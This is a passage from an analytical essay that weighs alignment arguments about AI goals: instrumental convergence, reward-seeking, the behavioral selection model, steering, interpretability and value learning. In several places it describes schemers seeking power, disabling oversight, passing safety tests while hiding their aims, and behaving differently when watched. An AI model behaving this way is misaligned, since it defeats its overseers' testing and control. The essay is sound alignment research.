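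Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective need not explain what a system does. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for N plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit and picks the safest. The program has a stored objective and an explicit search. But as N increases, it finds plans whose risk the estimator underestimates, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It doesn't start plotting to prevent lawsuits, which suggests that search may not be sufficient for coherent pursuit of a goal.

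Their own view, *goal reductionism*, is that talk of goals is only a way of categorizing patterns of behavior. They conclude that a system that behaves correctly in every scenario it is likely to encounter is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice". That seems too strong, because conditions change, as they did for the CoinRun agents, which had behaved correctly in all their training levels.

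### Instrumental convergence

Schemers seek power because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the more general idea that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. In the usual version, the agent reasons that it can't get what it wants while switched off, and so protects itself. Carlsmith thinks this version attributes goals to AIs in a sense strong enough to support talk of strategy, so it needs the fourth claim.

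In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version that doesn't assume the agent reasons. For example, a robot might be able to press its own off switch, which leads to one outcome, or go through a door and choose among three others. Any four different utilities can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest utility is behind the door, so going through is optimal. More generally, they proved that if one action keeps more outcomes within reach than another, in a precise sense, it is optimal for most ways of assigning the utilities.

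This version needs only the first claim, because it applies to optimal policies however they come about, including a lookup table that opens the door. But utility must depend on a fixed set of outcomes, since otherwise Shah's construction would supply a utility function for pressing the switch as easily as for opening the door.

The theorem can't be used to predict what a trained robot will do, because training doesn't choose one of the 24 orders at random, and programmers who reward the robot for switching off are trying to get one of the other six. Turner has since warned against using the theorem to forecast the behavior of trained systems. A later theorem by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drops the assumption that the policy is optimal and covers any decision-making process that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing its parameters. But it still counts parameter settings,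 so it has the same weakness as the counting argument.

If an AI's goals depend on context, the conclusion holds only while each goal lasts. A goal that ends with a coding task gives the AI a reason to acquire computing power for that task, but not to seek power that would be useful only next year.

### What reward reinforces

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an AI trained with rewards will not necessarily want reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot trained to pick up trash might acquire a computation that moves its arm whenever trash appears in the middle of its view. It would then earn reward without representing reward.

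This objection doesn't require any claim about what is inside a particular system. Turner's positive account does, because it says that training leaves an AI with many patterns that are each active in certain contexts. It needs something like the fourth claim for each pattern, but no overall goal. The usual reply to the objection is that training would also strengthen a computation that aimed at reward, if one appeared. That seems correct, so the objection refutes the claim that AIs must want reward, but not the claim that some will. Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout, has since extended his criticism to counting arguments, and thinks the alignment field is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas".

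Mallen and Shlegeris try to bring these positions together. They propose that we should expect an AI to have whatever *cognitive patterns* cause behavior that gets those patterns selected. A cognitive pattern is a computation in the AI that influences its actions, and a *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some result. To estimate how strongly training favors a motivation, they draw a causal graph. For a coding agent, the agent's actions affect which tests the code passes, the test results affect the reward, and the reward affects which patterns still have influence when people use the AI.

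Suppose an agent wants the reward recorded in a log file to be high. If it edits the file without changing the reward that training uses, this motivation gains no influence. If the easiest way to raise the recorded reward is to pass the tests, training will strengthen the motivation as much as if the agent had wanted to pass them.

Three kinds of motivation come out as equally fit in the simplest version of the model. They predict the same behavior in training but not elsewhere:

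| Motivation | In training | Offered a high reward for something harmful | Given a real chance to disable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | Scores as high as possible | Accepts | Depends on what it thinks will be rewarded |
| Schemes for long-term power | Scores as high as possible | May refuse, to protect its chance of being used | Likely to take it |
| Mixture of narrow motivations | Scores as high as possible | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |

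Mallen and Shlegeris write that describing an AI as having motivations is "just a model of the AI's input-output behavior". They add that their definition can describe any behavior, since each action could be its own motivation in its own context, as in Shah's construction. They welcome this because it allows one framework to cover both goals and habits. But the framework predicts what an AI will do in new situations only if a few motivations explain most of what it did before.

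The model therefore needs only the second claim to distinguish the three kinds, but more to choose among them. Since all three are equally fit, the choice depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, such as how few parameters a motivation takes to store and how quickly the AI can act on it. These are facts about the network's structure. Mallen and Shlegeris do give one reason based on training to doubt very fragmented motivations. When an AI enters an unfamiliar training environment and knows what would score well there, but has no habit that fits, training strengthens whatever general motivation leads it to act on that knowledge. But if a company uses only a handful of scoring methods, its AI might end up with one narrow motivation for each.

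Developers also select among models by testing them before release. Offering high reward for harmful behavior should expose an AI that seeks only reward, but a competent schemer might pass the same test. Repeated testing could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) still considers the model useful, especially in the short to medium term, but regrets not emphasizing what the model omits. The most important omission is that AIs may change their motivations by reflecting on them, and Mallen thinks this might turn out to be the main cause of their motivations. Mallen also expects AIs to influence one another through something like culture, once they can keep their behavior stable over long periods. Either process could make a prediction wrong even if it were based on a correct account of what training rewarded.

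### Steering without a mechanism

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to avoid any claim about mechanism. The *Resources for Chapter 3* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) explain that when they say an AI "wants" something, they mean that it "will behave as though it wants things", reliably steering toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They leave open whether it has anything like human desires.

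*The Road to Wanting*, also from the book's online material, illustrates this with wasps studied by the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. A wasp leaves a paralyzed cricket at the entrance of her burrow while she inspects the inside. Fabre moved the cricket away each time, and one wasp put it back and repeated the inspection forty times. In another colony, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. The second wasp behaves as though she can learn from experience, and we can say so without knowing how her nervous system produces this behavior.

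They argue that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will steer in this sense, but not toward exactly what their makers intended, and that a powerful system steering somewhere else is dangerous. Soares had defended the middle step in an earlier essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Aliens who watched early humans might have concluded that they acted as though they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that humans had been pursuing a messier set of goals, which happened to produce descendants in the old environment.

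This argument needs only the second claim, and the point about danger seems right. If a system reliably overcomes every attempt to stop it, whether it contains a goal makes no difference to the people trying to stop it. But "reliably" is a strong assumption. A chess program anticipates obstacles and adapts to them, yet it steers nothing beyond the board. Inferring a steady push toward one kind of future from skill at many tasks requires assuming that something stays the same across tasks, including in situations too dangerous to test. Behavior on ordinary tasks can't establish that, so evidence about the system's internal structure would help even here. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for still sounding as if they think in terms of utility functions.

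If an AI's goals are scattered, the argument gets weaker, but it doesn't necessarily fail. Humans have scattered goals and have still transformed the planet. Whether it fails depends on whether the AI's goals mostly cancel out or are served by the same thing, such as having more control.

### Reading an objective from a network

Many people hope to make AI safe by looking inside a network, finding its objective and checking whether that objective is acceptable. Reading the objective requires the third claim to be true, and relying on the reading requires the fourth, because a network can encode a goal it doesn't act on. The probes that predicted language models' rankings of outcomes met the first requirement but not the second. Even when both claims hold, a system's true internal objective can be a poor guide to what the whole system does, as in the hospital program.

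It may also be unclear whose objective a probe has found. Anthropic proposed in 2026 that a language model is best thought of as an actor or author who can simulate many characters, including the assistant people talk to. If so, the objective might belong only to a character the model can portray.

If a model's goals are scattered, we could still look for specific dangerous components, such as a representation of being watched that changes how the model behaves. *From personas to intentions* describes a less demanding project, which uses a model's behavior, its explanations and traces of its internal activity to reconstruct the unwritten principles it follows. The result could be a long list of rules and the contexts where they apply, which would be harder to check than one objective but much more realistic. Mallen and Shlegeris think that looking inside a model has an advantage over testing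 its behavior, because an AI may have no deliberate control over how its low-level computations look. They add that such methods may still be unreliable.

### Retargeting the search

In 2022 Wentworth proposed going a step further and changing the objective. His plan, known as *retargeting the search*, is roughly as follows:

1. Find the part of the network that does general-purpose search.
2. Find where that part receives its target.
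3. Find the network's own concept of what we want, such as following a person's instructions.
4. Make that concept the target.

The proposal is attractive because we would not have to train the right goal into the network or define it ourselves. But it requires more of the network's internal structure than any other item considered here. The network must have search, at least in Wentworth's broad sense, in a separate part with an identifiable target, and it must have a concept that means what we hope it means. Wentworth argues that general problem-solving ability needs a search that accepts many different targets, since solving a big problem involves solving many smaller ones. That is a good reason to expect some flexibility, though a system could accept new subproblems easily and still have its overall aims spread through its habits.

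Some retargeting already works on a small scale without a general search. Researchers partly redirected the maze network and made the Sokoban player take a longer route by editing their internal activity. If a model's goals are scattered, we could make many local changes like these, but each might work only in the contexts where someone had tested it.

Limiting what an AI can do requires much less knowledge of its goals. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes an approach that controls AIs' motivations as well as their options. Controls on options, such as restricted access to computers and money, work the same way on an AI that schemes and one that merely has bad habits, as long as the AI isn't capable enough to get around them.

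### Learning human values from behavior

In another family of proposals, the AI infers people's values from their behavior and then pursues those values. These proposals depend on the questionable assumption that the second claim is true of people. Some reasonably stable set of values must explain people's choices across situations, though the brain need not contain a utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these proposals also need assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

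Human choices can depend heavily on context. In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a set of dishes. People who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces offered about $33. People who saw only a larger set, with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones, offered about $23. Those who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one. An AI inferring how much people value the seven extra pieces would get opposite answers from people who saw one set and people who saw both.

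A defender can reply that the people who saw both sets were better informed, so their choices show what people really value. Most of us would probably agree, but that is one of the normative assumptions we would have to give the AI. An AI without a complete account of human values could still learn what people prefer in familiar settings, and check with them when different ways of putting the question lead to different answers. Companies already train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The reward fitted to those comparisons only has to predict them for this purpose, though it can fail when training pushes the model toward answers unlike any that people compared.

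### The verdicts

Most claims about danger depend only on a system's policy, meaning how it behaves across inputs. The reasons for expecting the danger, and the proposals for removing it from inside the network, generally also depend on the network's internal structure, such as whether it contains goals or search.

| Argument or proposal | Weakest claim that is enough | If goals are scattered or depend on context |
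|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimizers (Hubinger and colleagues) | Search by definition, but recoverable for the danger | Objectives can still be wrong, one context at a time |
| Scheming (Carlsmith) | Used | Possible in some contexts, but harder to sustain across all of them |
| Counting argument | Used, with the goal separable from the rest | Unclear what to count |
| Instrumental convergence, as reasoning | Used | Holds while each goal lasts |
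| Instrumental convergence, for optimal policies | Fit, with utility over fixed outcomes | Holds within each task that has a fixed goal |
| Reward is not the optimization target (Turner) | None as an objection, used for the positive account | Unaffected, since this is what it predicts |
| Behavioral selection (Mallen and Shlegeris) | Recoverable, with facts about structure to break ties | Still applies, but predicts much less |
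| Steering is enough (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Recoverable | Weaker, unless the goals agree on something like gaining control |
| Reading off the objective | Used | Can find particular dangerous ingredients, or a list of rules |
| Retargeting the search (Wentworth) | Search, with a separate target | Local edits that need testing in each context |
| Learning human values from behavior | Recoverable, about people | Can learn preferences in familiar settings and ask about the rest |
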